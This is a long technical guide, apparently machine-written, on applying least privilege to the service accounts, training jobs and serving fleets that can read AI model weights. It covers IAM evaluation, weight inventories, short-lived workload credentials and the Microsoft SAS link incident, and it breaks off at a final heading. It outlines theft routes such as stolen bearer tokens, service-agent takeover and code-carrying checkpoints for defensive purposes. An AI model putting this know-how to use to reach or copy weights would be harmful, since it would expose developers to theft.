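# Least privilege for the service accounts, training jobs and inference workloads that handle model weights

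## What machine identities are and why they matter for model weights

Least privilege is a principle of computer security: every person and every program should hold only the access rights that their work requires. At a company that trains large AI models, the principle matters most for the files that hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Programs do nearly all of the reading and writing of those files. Training jobs write them, evaluators test them, build systems package them, and large fleets of servers load them to answer users. Each program has to prove who it is before it can open a file, and it does so with a machine identity, an account that software uses instead of a person. (Security vendors often say "non-human identity" for the same thing.)

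Weights attract thieves because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND (2024), a US research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights. Once they have these, the developer can neither monitor nor restrict what they do with the model.

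### One set of weights, from training to users

A large training run spreads one model across many machines for weeks or months. A checkpoint writer, either part of the training program or a helper process beside it, periodically saves a copy of the current weights, usually with the rest of the training state, to a bucket (a named container for files in cloud storage). This copy is called a checkpoint. When a machine fails, the training job reads the latest checkpoint and resumes from it. Because checkpoints are big, a cleanup program usually deletes old ones. So even before the weights leave training, the writer has to create files, the restarting job has to read files from its own run, and the cleanup program has to delete files.

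Evaluators load a checkpoint, test the model and record the scores, so they need to read weights but never write them. Researchers may also start fine-tuning jobs, which train a finished model a little further, so they read one checkpoint and write another.

Once the company picks a checkpoint to release, its build system (the automation that tests, packages and releases code, also called CI/CD) converts the weights into a format that suits the servers, often with less precise numbers to save memory, and writes a release copy. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* advises companies that run models on Google's clusters to sign weights cryptographically before publishing them, so that a check at deployment can catch tampering. The serving fleet, the machines that answer users' requests, then reads the release copy, and new machines read it too when they start up to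 meet rising demand.

Backup jobs, the scheduler that launches everything, and the key management service that holds the encryption keys support these programs. Weights rarely follow such a simple path, though. RAND warned that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work with them, and that a company may have several copies that nobody tracks. Each stray copy has its own set of programs that can read it.

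### Accounts, roles, policies and tokens

In computer security, a "principal" is anything that can hold rights. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. An employee's login is a principal, and so is a service account, the usual form of machine identity in cloud platforms and in Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines.

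A program that signs in as a service account can reach everything the account can, as Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains. If the program needs one folder and the account can open ten, the program can open all ten. Google Cloud also points out in its security guidance that a service account is both a principal, which can hold rights to a bucket, and a resource, which other people and programs can hold rights to use. Securing one therefore means checking both what it can do and who can act as it.

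AWS, Amazon's cloud, answers those two questions in two separate documents attached to a role. A role is a set of permissions that an identity can take on for a limited time. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role belongs to no single person and has no password or permanent key. Whoever takes it on gets temporary credentials, good for 12 hours at most, and gives up their own permissions until they leave it. The role's permission policy lists which actions it may take on which resources, and its trust policy lists who may take it on. For a role that evaluators use, the permission policy might allow reading one run's checkpoints, and the trust policy might admit only the evaluation service. A reviewer who reads only the permission policy won't learn who can take on the role, which is at least as important when the role can read weights.

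The program must then send a credential with each request, often a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. Google's access tokens are bearer tokens. Google Cloud warns that they aren't tied to a particular application, so a thief who gets one can do whatever the rightful program could. AWS's temporary credentials include a secret used to sign each request, but a thief who copies the whole set can sign requests too.

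### How a cloud decides one request

Say an evaluator asks to read a checkpoint. As AWS's *How IAM works* describes it, the request arrives with the principal, the action, the resource and some surrounding facts, such as the network address, the time and whether the connection uses encryption. (IAM stands for identity and access management, the part of the cloud that checks rights.) AWS collects every policy that applies and goes through them in an order that AWS (2025) sets out in its documentation, roughly as follows:

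1. The starting answer is no.
2. If any policy contains an explicit denial that matches the request, the answer stays no, whatever the other policies allow.
3. If the organization has set outer limits on all its accounts, those limits must allow the request.
4. Some policy must allow the request. It can be a policy on the principal or a policy on the resource, and for most resources within a single AWS account either one is enough.
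5. With a few exceptions, any cap on the principal, or on its current session, must allow the request as well.

A policy can also include conditions. For example, an evaluator might have read access only from the company's own network, or only until a set date.

AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the example of a user named Carlos, who has full rights to his own bucket and an explicit ban on every bucket with "log" in its name. When he tries to save a file to a logs bucket by mistake, AWS refuses as soon as it finds the ban. He can then save to his own bucket because his policy and the bucket's policy both allow it, though either alone would have been enough.

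An evaluator may be able to read the release bucket even if its own permission policy doesn't mention the bucket, because the bucket may have a policy that grants the evaluator access. Someone who checks only the evaluator's policy could miss this. (Trust policies and encryption key policies are stricter and must allow the principal explicitly.) The ban in the example works on bucket names, so it doesn't cover a log saved in a bucket called something else. A ban on reading "checkpoints" would likewise miss a stray copy under another name.

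### The principle of least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The shorter list may be the most practical benefit for weights, because an investigator can go through the histories of six identities that could have read a leaked checkpoint, but may never find the source of the leak if four hundred could have read it.

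The 1975 wording covers programs as well as users, but later guidance doesn't always. RAND's benchmark sorts protections into five security levels and lists least privilege at the lowest, but words it for staff. Users get the lowest privilege necessary, according to a few predefined roles such as engineering, human resources and IT. A lab could meet that requirement even if its checkpoint writer could delete every model the company owns. At a higher level, RAND does ask that any code with access to the weights offer only simple forms of access. Google's guide for AI workloads addresses machine identities more directly, and tells companies to restrict access to weights to specific service accounts and to people with a documented need.

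### Why machines end up with the broadest rights

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems deny access by default, partly because the resulting mistakes are easy to spot. If someone forgets to grant a right, a program breaks, a user complains and somebody fixes it. But nobody complains that a job has too much access, so nearly all corrections add access. This effect is stronger for software than for staff.

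A program that is refused access gets an error code and often stops, whereas a person can read the message, ask a manager and try again. Whoever sets up a training job therefore has to guess in advance every permission it may need over several weeks, including those for rare events such as a restart from an old checkpoint. AWS tells newcomers in its FAQ that if they don't know which specific permissions they need, they can start with broader ones and reduce them afterwards. This is reasonable advice, but it sets no deadline, and because the job already works, the extra permissions may never be removed.

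Granting too little access can also cost a company more right away than granting too much. For example, a training run on 10,000 chips costs $20,000 an hour at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. If the checkpoint writer lacks permission to create a file in a new folder, and the job crashes three hours after its last good save, the company loses $60,000 of computing, plus the cost of the delay. Giving the writer access to the whole bucket would have cost nothing that day. An engineer who has been through one such crash will probably, and understandably, grant access to the whole bucket next time.

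Teams also reuse accounts. Google Cloud says that when several applications share a service account, their needs diverge and the account accumulates the permissions of all of them. When one application is retired, nobody can tell whether the account still needs all its permissions. Teams can also end up sharing an account without choosing to. Some Google services create a default service account that, depending on the organization's settings, automatically gets a role that can read and modify everything in the project. A virtual machine launched without a specified account can end up running as that default account. Customers can turn off the automatic grant, but default accounts that already have the role keep it.

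When an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves, a process reviews their account and adjusts or closes it. Service accounts have no such events to prompt a review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that organizations create machine identities outside this process, embed them in code, give them standing access (rights they hold even when not using them) and never certify them. Google suggests treating a service account as part of the resource it serves, so that when a virtual machine is deleted, its account is deleted too.

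Machine identities also far outnumber human ones, though the exact ratio is unclear. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites industry figures: Entro Labs, a security vendor, found 144 non-human identities for every human one in the first half of 2025, up from 92 a year earlier, while a report by the research firm ESG put the average at 20. The sevenfold gap suggests that the two counted different things, and Entro Labs has a commercial interest in a high number. A high count isn't bad in itself. Google recommends a separate service account for each application, which raises the count, and a hundred narrow accounts are safer than twenty that can each read every checkpoint.

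### Two ways the rights get abused

Outsiders can steal a machine's credentials. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used a stolen API key for three weeks at the expense of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An API key is a stored secret that software presents in place of a password. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Cloud, 2026) describes underground markets for such credentials. Fraudulent charges in some of the cases behind that research passed $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

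Those thieves wanted free use of models, which is worth less than the weights, but the same method can be used to steal weights. A stolen credential gives an attacker the access of the account behind it, and some accounts can reach checkpoints. The size of frontier weights does help make theft easier to monitor or prevent, as RAND expected, but at one gigabyte per second an attacker can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, well within the life of a one-hour token.

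An employee may be able to use a service account's access to model weights without stealing its credentials. Suppose a researcher's own account can't read the weights of an unreleased model, but the researcher can log in to a machine whose service account can. Google Cloud notes that anyone with shell access to such a machine can run code that reaches whatever the service account can reach. Permission to change an automated pipeline can have the same effect. Google doesn't count this as impersonation, which means obtaining credentials for another identity and acting as it, because only the service account authenticates. The audit log will record the service account and may not show that the researcher was involved.

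*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), which covers how AI agents sign in to company tools, describes the same problem as a "confused deputy", in which a program with strong rights does something for a person who lacks them. Its remedy is to check that the user is allowed to use a given service account before the account's credential is used. Many systems that run jobs for people have no such check. An AI agent that can submit jobs is in much the same position as the researcher, and it can try many more jobs.

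Defenses against credential theft may do little against misuse by employees. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a copied credential, but they barely hinder an employee who can log in again. Narrow rights limit both, because neither can reach more than the account can. The two abuses also overlap, since an outsider who takes over an employee's laptop can do whatever the employee could.

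Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Either way, the number is of little use if it leaves out everyone who can run code under an account that reads the weights.

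## Listing every machine identity that can reach the weights

Reading each service account's permission policy can miss programs that reach the weights through rights granted in a bucket's own policy. It also requires a complete list of accounts, which few companies seem to have. *The logins that were never a person* (Heaton, 2026) reports on a survey of 750 security leaders, in which 95% of organizations believed they had adequate visibility of their machine accounts but only 36% monitored them. SpyCloud, which ran the survey, sells protection for such accounts, so the exact figures deserve some doubt.

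It works better to find every copy of the weights first, then ask which identities can reach each one. RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, with access control. That is a good start, but an inventory limited to production models would miss checkpoints from halfway through a training run and copies that researchers made for experiments.

### Finding the copies

A current run's checkpoints are the easiest copies to find, since the training job's settings include the folder it saves them to. There can be hundreds of them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a cluster of 63 machines, 60 of which trained a large language model together. The job saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each, one every 2.2 hours for most of the period. Storage use grew by about 510 TB, mainly because of checkpoints, so the team seems to have kept most of them.

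Copies of the weights also include the release copy and its compressed versions, often one for each type of chip in the serving fleet. A compressed version may be nearly as useful to a thief as the original, and it takes less time to copy. Serving machines also tend to keep a cached copy on their own disks so that they can restart quickly. RAND sensibly recommends backing up weights regularly, but a backup may sit in an account that the model's team never checks.

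Google Cloud suggests k8s-aibom, a tool that inventories the models and datasets in a Kubernetes cluster. It probably won't find a copy of the weights in a researcher's storage folder. Sorting folders by total size should find many of these copies, whatever their names, because little else at a lab takes up so much space apart from training data.

A list of stored files leaves out copies of the weights held in memory. On Lablup's cluster, each save went from the accelerators (the chips that do the training) to a staging area in the machine's ordinary memory, then to storage. The operating system also kept recently read files in memory, and some restarted jobs reused data left from an earlier session. A machine may therefore still hold parts of a model after the job that loaded it has ended.

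Newer designs keep more of these copies to recover faster from crashes. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that always keeps a recent snapshot of the training state in ordinary memory and a replica in another machine's memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints, which record only changes, in local and neighboring memory and sends full ones to remote storage. In both cases, anyone with administrator access to the right machines may be able to reach weights without accessing a storage bucket.

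The last copy is in accelerator memory, where the model runs. Google Cloud offers machines that encrypt memory while a program uses it, but warns that they don't protect against authorized users with access to the machine. The inventory should therefore treat every training and serving machine as holding all or part of a copy, and list who can log in to it.

### Five questions about each copy

For each copy, the reviewer answers the following questions:

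1. Who can read it, whether the right comes from an identity's own policy or from the bucket's?
2. Who can write, replace or delete it? Some checkpoint formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. Someone who can replace a checkpoint may therefore be able to run code as the evaluator that opens it next.
3. Who can change its access rules? An identity that can edit the bucket's policy can often give itself the right to read, even if it has no such right today.
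4. Who can use its encryption key? If the lab encrypts its checkpoints under a key that it controls, a reader usually needs the right to use that key as well as the right to read the file. Anyone who can edit the key's policy belongs on the list too.
5. Who can launch something that can do any of this? A job scheduler may have no right to the weights and still be able to start a job under an account that does. So may anyone who can submit jobs to it.

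The first four questions can mostly be answered by reading policies, which software can do. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer starts from the resource in the same way. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, an administrator picks the resources to watch, and the tool combines all the policies that apply to work out which users and roles have access. Because it works from policies, it also finds identities that could read a bucket but never have.

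When AWS (2025) announced the tool, it covered only one kind of file storage and two kinds of database. It can't analyze organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. It also won't help with a shared file system like the one on Lablup's cluster, where the reviewer has to find out which machines can connect and which user accounts the programs on them run under.

The fifth question is the hardest because an identity can reach the weights through a chain of several others. Finding these chains requires searching the whole graph of which identities can act as which others.

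### Identities that reviews usually miss

Cloud providers, not the lab, create some of the identities with access. They run many of their services under their own accounts inside the customer's project, and Google calls these accounts service agents. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google creates an agent at some point after a customer starts using the service, and often automatically grants it a role on the whole project. Google can introduce new agents at any time. Current ones include those for its AI platform, backups and logging. Notes from a security conference, *BSides Las Vegas 2026* (2026), describe an audit that counted 200 agents across 153 services, with 4,353 permissions.

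An attacker could reach the weights through a service agent. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, showed how an attacker could misuse an AI agent deployed on Google's platform to take over the service agent behind it. The researchers gained read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project, according to the trade outlet Security MEA. A lab's checkpoints could be stolen this way if they are stored in the same project where staff try out AI agents.

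The console also hides service agents unless a reviewer ticks "Include Google-provided role grants". In the forum thread *Kubernetes Engine Node Service Agent doesn't exist*, a user who had ticked that box still couldn't find the agent. AWS's tools have similar gaps. Their findings on access from outside the organization omit AWS's own services, and their search for unused rights skips service-linked roles, which belong to an AWS service.

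The lab's own infrastructure adds more identities. A replication role, which copies each new file to a second bucket, has to be able to read every file it copies. Each machine in a cluster usually also has a node account for downloading software and sending logs. Unless administrators prevent it, any program on the machine may be able to use that account, so if the account has access to checkpoints, every job that runs on the machine may have it too.

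Kubernetes clusters also run controllers, programs that manage other programs. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) found that operators, a common type of controller, usually hold substantial permissions across namespaces, which separate teams within a cluster. An operator installed to manage databases might therefore be able to start a job in the namespace where training runs. Attackers can also trick a badly written operator into misusing its permissions.

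Crash-dump collectors are probably the least expected machine identities on the list. When a program crashes, the machine may save the contents of its memory to a file so that engineers can find the cause. If the program was serving a model, the file can contain weights. A collector then uploads the file, often to a folder that is unrelated to models and that many engineers can open.

Log collectors usually run on every machine and have permission to read files there. On Lablup's cluster, five organizations shared one monitoring system. It gathered performance measurements, not weights, but a reviewer should still check which account such a collector runs under and what else that account can open.

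### What to record

The inventory needs one row for each combination of identity and copy, with the rights that the five questions turned up and these fields:

| Field | What to write down | What should worry a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named person who answers for the identity | The person has left or changed teams |
| Purpose | The program that uses it, and what for | Several unrelated programs, or nobody knows |
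| Credential type | Temporary credentials, a stored key or a signed link | A stored key more than 90 days old |
| Last use | When it last read or wrote this copy | No use since the run ended |
| Last review | The date, and who did it | No review since someone created the identity |

The owner is often the hardest field to fill. Heaton points out that the person who set up an account may have been a contractor who left years ago, and that nobody took it over. If no one claims an identity, the lab can suspend it and see who reports a problem, preferably not during a training run.

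Last use is easier to fill in because the cloud provider records it. AWS, for example, keeps last-accessed information for every role. The 90-day threshold comes from *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (2026), a set of test questions for AI agents that check access rights. It also includes a question about which roles trust accounts outside the organization, which is worth adding for any role that can read weights. For the last field, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing machine identities on the same cycle as people's accounts.

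### An example lab

As a worked example, an invented lab trains one model for 30 days on 512 nodes (machines in a cluster). The job writes a 2 TB checkpoint every two hours, and the lab keeps all 360 of them, 720 TB in total. The lab also has 4 evaluation nodes, 1 export node that prepares the release copy, and 300 serving nodes. All 817 nodes share one service account, which can read every copy of the weights.

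*BitSnap* (2025) reports a 2.3 TB checkpoint for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That is about 13 bytes per parameter, because a checkpoint holds the training state as well as the weights. The weights alone would take about 350 GB at two bytes each, and a thief could copy them in about six minutes at one gigabyte per second.

With the release copy, there are 361 copies. A simple way to measure how much access the shared account gives is to count pairs of a node and a copy that it can read:

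| Nodes | Number | Pairs open now | Pairs needed at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 512 | 184,832 | 512 |
| Evaluation | 4 | 1,444 | 4 |
| Export | 1 | 361 | 1 |
| Serving | 300 | 108,300 | 300 |
| Total | 817 | 294,937 | 817 |

The last column assumes that each node needs to read at most one copy at a time. For example, a training node reads the latest checkpoint when the job restarts, and a serving node reads the release copy. Under that assumption, the lab could close all but 817 of its 294,937 pairs, a 361-fold reduction, without breaking any program.

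The risk of theft would fall by much less than that. The checkpoint from the first day is worth very little and the last one is worth about as much as the model itself, but both add equally to the count. More importantly, every node can still reach one full copy, and for the serving nodes that copy is the finished model. A thief who takes over a single serving node probably gets what they wanted, whether 817 pairs are open or 294,937. Narrowing access does protect the unreleased checkpoints from someone who breaks into the serving fleet. If the shared account can also write, as the training job requires to save its work, narrowing also prevents that person from altering or deleting them.

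The count also covers only the copies the lab knows about. If a forgotten replication job had copied the storage to a second place that the shared account could read, the true number of open pairs would be 589,874.

### The storage link that Microsoft couldn't list

A careful inventory can still miss a credential if the storage system has no record of it. In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published some image-recognition models on GitHub with a link to download them. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the security company found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for exposed storage. The link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private files. The files included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

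The link also gave full control, so anyone who had it could have overwritten or deleted the files. Wiz pointed out that the model files used a format that can run code when a program opens them. An attacker could have planted code in the models and reached everyone who downloaded them from what looked like a trustworthy source.

The link first appeared on GitHub on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, nearly three years after it first appeared. Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

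Microsoft calls such a link in its Azure Storage service a shared access signature, or SAS. The web address lists what the holder may do, to which files and until when, followed by a signature computed from those terms and the storage account's secret key. Azure allows any request that has a valid signature and stays within the terms. The creator's own computer does the signing, so Azure doesn't log the link's creation or keep a record of the link that an administrator could list. The storage account looked private to anyone who checked its settings. Microsoft's security guidance, *Create SAS token*, says it's hard to tell whether valid links exist until someone uses them.

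Microsoft's scanner for leaked credentials had found this link on GitHub, but the company wrongly treated the finding as a false positive. Microsoft blamed the researcher's mistake and insisted that the SAS feature had no vulnerability. Wiz thought account-wide links were too hard to track and advised against using them to share files externally. For anyone making an inventory, Wiz has the better argument, because a careful reviewer could have listed who had access to the files and still missed that anyone on the internet could read them.

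The inventory can get around this by listing the storage account's secret key as an identity, along with everyone who can fetch it, because each of them can create links. Storage logs help a little, but they show only the links that people use, and administrators have to turn them on for each account. A lab can cancel an account-wide link only by replacing the key, which also cancels every other link signed with it. A lab that can't tell which links exist could replace the key between training runs and see what stops working.

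Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* now recommends platform-managed identities, or else links that depend on a user's own sign-in. Wiz says these links last at most seven days. Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025) warns that attackers actively look for large stores of data in Azure, so the danger remains.

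## Replacing stored keys with workload identity and short-lived credentials

Microsoft's storage link stayed dangerous for nearly three years because a stored secret works until it expires or someone replaces it. Many service accounts have the same weakness. An engineer creates a key for the account and pastes it into a job's settings, and anyone who later finds a copy in a log, disk image or old backup can act as the account. Kubernetes used to create such secrets by default. *KEP-1205*, the design proposal for replacing them, pointed out that a stolen token worked for as long as the service account existed.

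Workload identity removes the need for stored keys, which can end up in logs. The platform (a cloud, or a cluster's own software) checks what a running program is and where it runs, then issues it a signed document with the results. The program exchanges this document for short-lived credentials, which usually expire within an hour.

### The exchange, step by step

Suppose the example lab trains in a Kubernetes cluster and keeps its checkpoints in an AWS bucket. The checkpoint writer gets access to the bucket as follows:

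1. The cluster confirms that the node is one of its own and that the writer is running there under a particular service account. The usual term for such checks is attestation.
2. The cluster issues an identity document for the writer and signs it with a private key.
3. The writer sends the document to AWS's token service and names the role it wants.
4. The token service checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the document with the role's trust policy.
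5. If everything matches, the token service returns temporary credentials for the role. The writer saves its checkpoint with them, and repeats the exchange before they expire.

In the format that Kubernetes uses, the main fields of the writer's document would look like this:

| Field | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The training cluster's own address | Who signed the document |
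| Subject | system:serviceaccount:training:checkpoint-writer | Which service account it is for, here "checkpoint-writer" in the namespace "training" |
| Audience | AWS's token service | Who should accept it |
| Expiry | 3,600 seconds after issue | When it stops working |

The cluster publishes its public key, so AWS can check the signature without sharing a secret with the lab. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a caller needs no AWS credentials to request the exchange. Anyone on the internet can therefore try it, and only the signature check and the trust policy keep them out. The writer's trust policy should name the cluster as issuer and require the exact subject and audience shown in the table.

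### How SPIRE checks the node and the program

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it, both in clouds and on a company's own machines. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes an agent on every node and a central server that holds the signing keys and a register of known workloads.

The agent first has to prove which machine it is on. On AWS, it presents an identity document that AWS gave the machine, and the server confirms with AWS that the document is genuine. On other machines, the proof can be a key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip, or a single-use join token. The server then issues the agent its own identity.

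When the checkpoint writer needs an identity, it contacts the agent over a local connection without a password. The agent gets the writer's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up facts such as the user ID, the file path, or the Kubernetes namespace and service account. It compares these facts with the register and returns the matching identity document.

The identity proves only that a program met the conditions in its register entry. If the writer's entry lists just a user ID, any program running under that user ID qualifies. The lab could also require the file path, since a program must meet every condition in the entry. Even then, a writer that has loaded a tampered library would pass, because these conditions cover how the program started and reveal little about what its code does.

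A SPIRE agent fetches identity documents in advance for every workload that the server assigns to its node, and keeps them in memory. An attacker with administrator rights on the node can probably get all of them. The lab should therefore register the evaluator's identity for the 4 evaluation nodes only, so that none of the 512 training nodes holds it.

By default, SPIRE's identity certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

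### Kubernetes tokens that last longer than they seem to

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a node. When a pod starts, the kubelet (the Kubernetes agent on each node) requests a token for the pod's service account and puts it in a file that the pod can read. The token lasts an hour by default, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*.

In practice, a Kubernetes service account token may last a year. Kubernetes extends tokens to that length by default to ease the move away from the old permanent ones, according to a configuration check published by Tenable, a security company. The sample token in Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* has a warning time about an hour after issue and expires 365 days after issue. Administrators can usually turn the extension off, but Red Hat's *Chapter 16. Using bound service account tokens*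 warns that customers of OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, can't. To check the actual token lifetime in a cluster, a reviewer can decode one of its tokens and subtract the issue time from the expiry time.

Kubernetes also has no command to cancel a single token. An administrator can delete the pod, and within about a minute the cluster will refuse the pod's tokens. But an outside service that checks only the signature, as a cloud's token service normally does, will still accept them until they expire. So if the writer's token leaks, deleting the writer's pod may interrupt the training run without ending the thief's access.

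Administrators can still create permanent tokens by hand. These belong in the inventory with the stored keys.

### Lifetimes in the three large clouds

The clouds follow the same pattern with different limits:

| Credential | Default lifetime | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS temporary credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours, up to a maximum set on the role |
| Google Cloud access token | 1 hour | Up to 12 hours for service accounts, if the organization allows it |
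| Microsoft Entra access token | 60 to 90 minutes | About 24 hours for managed identities |

Microsoft Entra is Microsoft's sign-in service, and managed identities are accounts that Azure assigns to machines and services. When a program on AWS uses one role to take on another, AWS limits the resulting session to one hour, even if the role allows longer sessions. Requests for more time fail.

On EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, a pod can get credentials in two ways. In the older scheme, from 2019, the program makes the exchange itself, as in the steps above. In the newer one, EKS Pod Identity, an agent on each node makes the exchange and passes the credentials to the pod. AWS labels these credentials with the names of the cluster, namespace and service account, so a lab can write one role that gives each pod access only to the folder with a matching label. However, the pod's identity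 token lasts 24 hours, according to AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*.

Google Cloud recommends its own version, Workload Identity Federation for GKE, for every production cluster. It also recommends nodes that can prove their identity, so that an attacker can't pass off another machine as one of them. Microsoft's version works much like the AWS exchange. An administrator records the issuer, subject and audience that an Azure identity should accept.

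### What the lab gains over a 30-day run

A stored key created on the first day of the example lab's run works for all 720 hours, and for longer if nobody deletes it afterwards. A copied one-hour token works for an hour at most, or half an hour on average if the thief copies it at a random moment. How much of this 720-fold difference the lab actually gets depends on how the attacker works:

| What happens on day 1 | Access during the run with a stored key | Access during the run with one-hour tokens |
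|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies the credential and uses it at once | 720 hours | Up to 1 hour |
| The credential ends up in a log, where an attacker finds it a week later | 552 hours | None |
| An attacker controls a node for ten days | 720 hours | Up to 241 hours |

The gain is clearest in the second case, because leaked secrets often go unnoticed for a while and a short-lived token will have expired by the time someone finds it. If the Microsoft link had expired after an hour, it would no longer have worked when Wiz found it.

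Short-lived tokens hinder a fast attacker less. Copying the lab's weights takes about six minutes, so a one-hour token gives the attacker more than enough time. A stored key, though, would also let them copy every checkpoint as it appeared for a month, since each takes about 33 minutes to copy and the lab writes one every two hours. With a single token from day 1, they get only the first day's nearly worthless weights. To stop a fast attacker by lifetime alone, the lab would need tokens that last less than six minutes, and AWS's minimum is 15. Even tokens that short might not work, because a download that has already started may finish after the credential expires.

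An attacker running code on a node can keep getting fresh credentials, either by reading the token file each time the kubelet renews it or by asking the SPIRE agent for a new document from a process that meets the register's conditions. Short lifetimes help only once the lab has removed the attacker, who then loses access within an hour instead of keeping a copied key. But ten days of access is more than enough to steal a model. Against this attacker, the lab has to rely on narrow rights, noticing the intrusion, and keeping people off the nodes. Google Cloud advises labs to restrict shell access and debugging on any node that handles weights.

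The one-hour figure also assumes that the thief copied only the final credentials. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* warns that someone who gets the pod's identity token can exchange it for AWS credentials. A thief could do this in the token's last minute, so the two lifetimes add up. A one-hour identity token and a one-hour session give a thief almost two hours, while a 24-hour identity token gives more than a day. A five-minute SPIRE token and AWS's shortest session would give 20 minutes. Many labs probably shorten only the session lifetime, because that setting is easier to find.

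### Tokens that only the right machine can use

Kubernetes calls its newer tokens "bound", and Google Cloud describes them as bound by time, audience and object. The object is usually the pod, so the token should stop working when the pod is gone. While the token is valid, a thief can still use it from another machine, because it is a bearer token.

The token does contain the name of the node. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, which proposed this, suggested that a receiving service could compare the name with the calling machine's identity and reject a token replayed from elsewhere. Kubernetes itself doesn't verify the node name when a program uses the token, so the protection exists only where the receiving service makes the comparison. Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* describes a node check for tokens on clusters that run Kubernetes 1.28 or later.

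Another approach is to bind the credential to a private key. SPIRE's certificates can work this way. When two programs connect using mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates, each must prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate. A thief therefore needs the key as well as the certificate, so the protection is strongest when the key stays inside a chip that won't release it. SPIRE can use such a chip to identify the node, but ordinary workloads usually keep their keys in memory or in a file.

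Cloud storage services mostly accept credentials that work from anywhere, so a lab that keeps its weights in a bucket may not be able to use key binding for them. It can get some of the benefit by requiring requests to come from its own network. Google Cloud sells a broader version, VPC Service Controls, and says that attackers can't take data out of the protected area even with stolen credentials. That is a strong claim from a vendor. Still, a network condition is easy to add and would stop a thief who has only a copied token. It would not stop an attacker on the node, who is already inside the network and can use the key there.

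### Choosing a lifetime and planning for outages

The kubelet renews a token after 80% of its lifetime, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. It therefore renews a one-hour token at 48 minutes. If the token service fails, the program keeps access for between 12 minutes and an hour, depending on how recently the kubelet renewed the token.

The application also has to read the renewed token from the file, because Kubernetes doesn't do this for it. Checking the file every five minutes is often good enough. A program that reads the token only at startup will fail when its first token expires, so this fault is likely if a job always fails about an hour after it starts. The one-year extension can hide the fault for months, so a lab should test its programs before turning the extension off.

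If an outage stops the checkpoint writer from saving at the usual time and a machine then fails just before the next save, the run loses almost four hours of work instead of two. The example lab's 512 training nodes have eight chips each and cost $8,192 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, so the extra two hours cost about $16,000. The lab can reduce this risk by renewing the credential halfway through its lifetime, which leaves 30 minutes to spare, and by having the writer keep its latest snapshot in memory and retry the save.

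The writer can also have longer sessions than other programs, because a 12-hour credential that can only add files to one folder is of little use to someone who wants to steal weights. Evaluators and the export job should get short sessions, even if they fail more often, because a 12-hour credential that can read the finished model is much more dangerous.

AWS's token service returns a specific error when it can't reach the identity provider, and AWS recommends retrying only a limited number of times. If the token service is unreachable in one region, programs can call it in another, but only if this was set up beforehand. SPIRE agents cache identity documents, so programs keep working for a while if the server goes down, but new or restarted nodes can't join until it returns.

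By default, the SPIRE server accepts one node identity check per second from each network address. If all 512 training nodes restart together and reach the server through a single shared address, their identity checks take eight and a half minutes. An engineer who doesn't know about the limit might mistake this delay for an outage.

Leaving a stored key in place as a fallback defeats the purpose of replacing it, and this can happen by accident. AWS's software libraries look for credentials in a fixed order and use the first they find. If an old key comes earlier in that order than Pod Identity, a job will keep using the key even after an administrator sets up Pod Identity. This lets the administrator set up the new identity without breaking anything, but the migration isn't finished until someone removes the key. If the key's last-used date keeps changing, some program is still using it.

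### Mistakes that let in the wrong program

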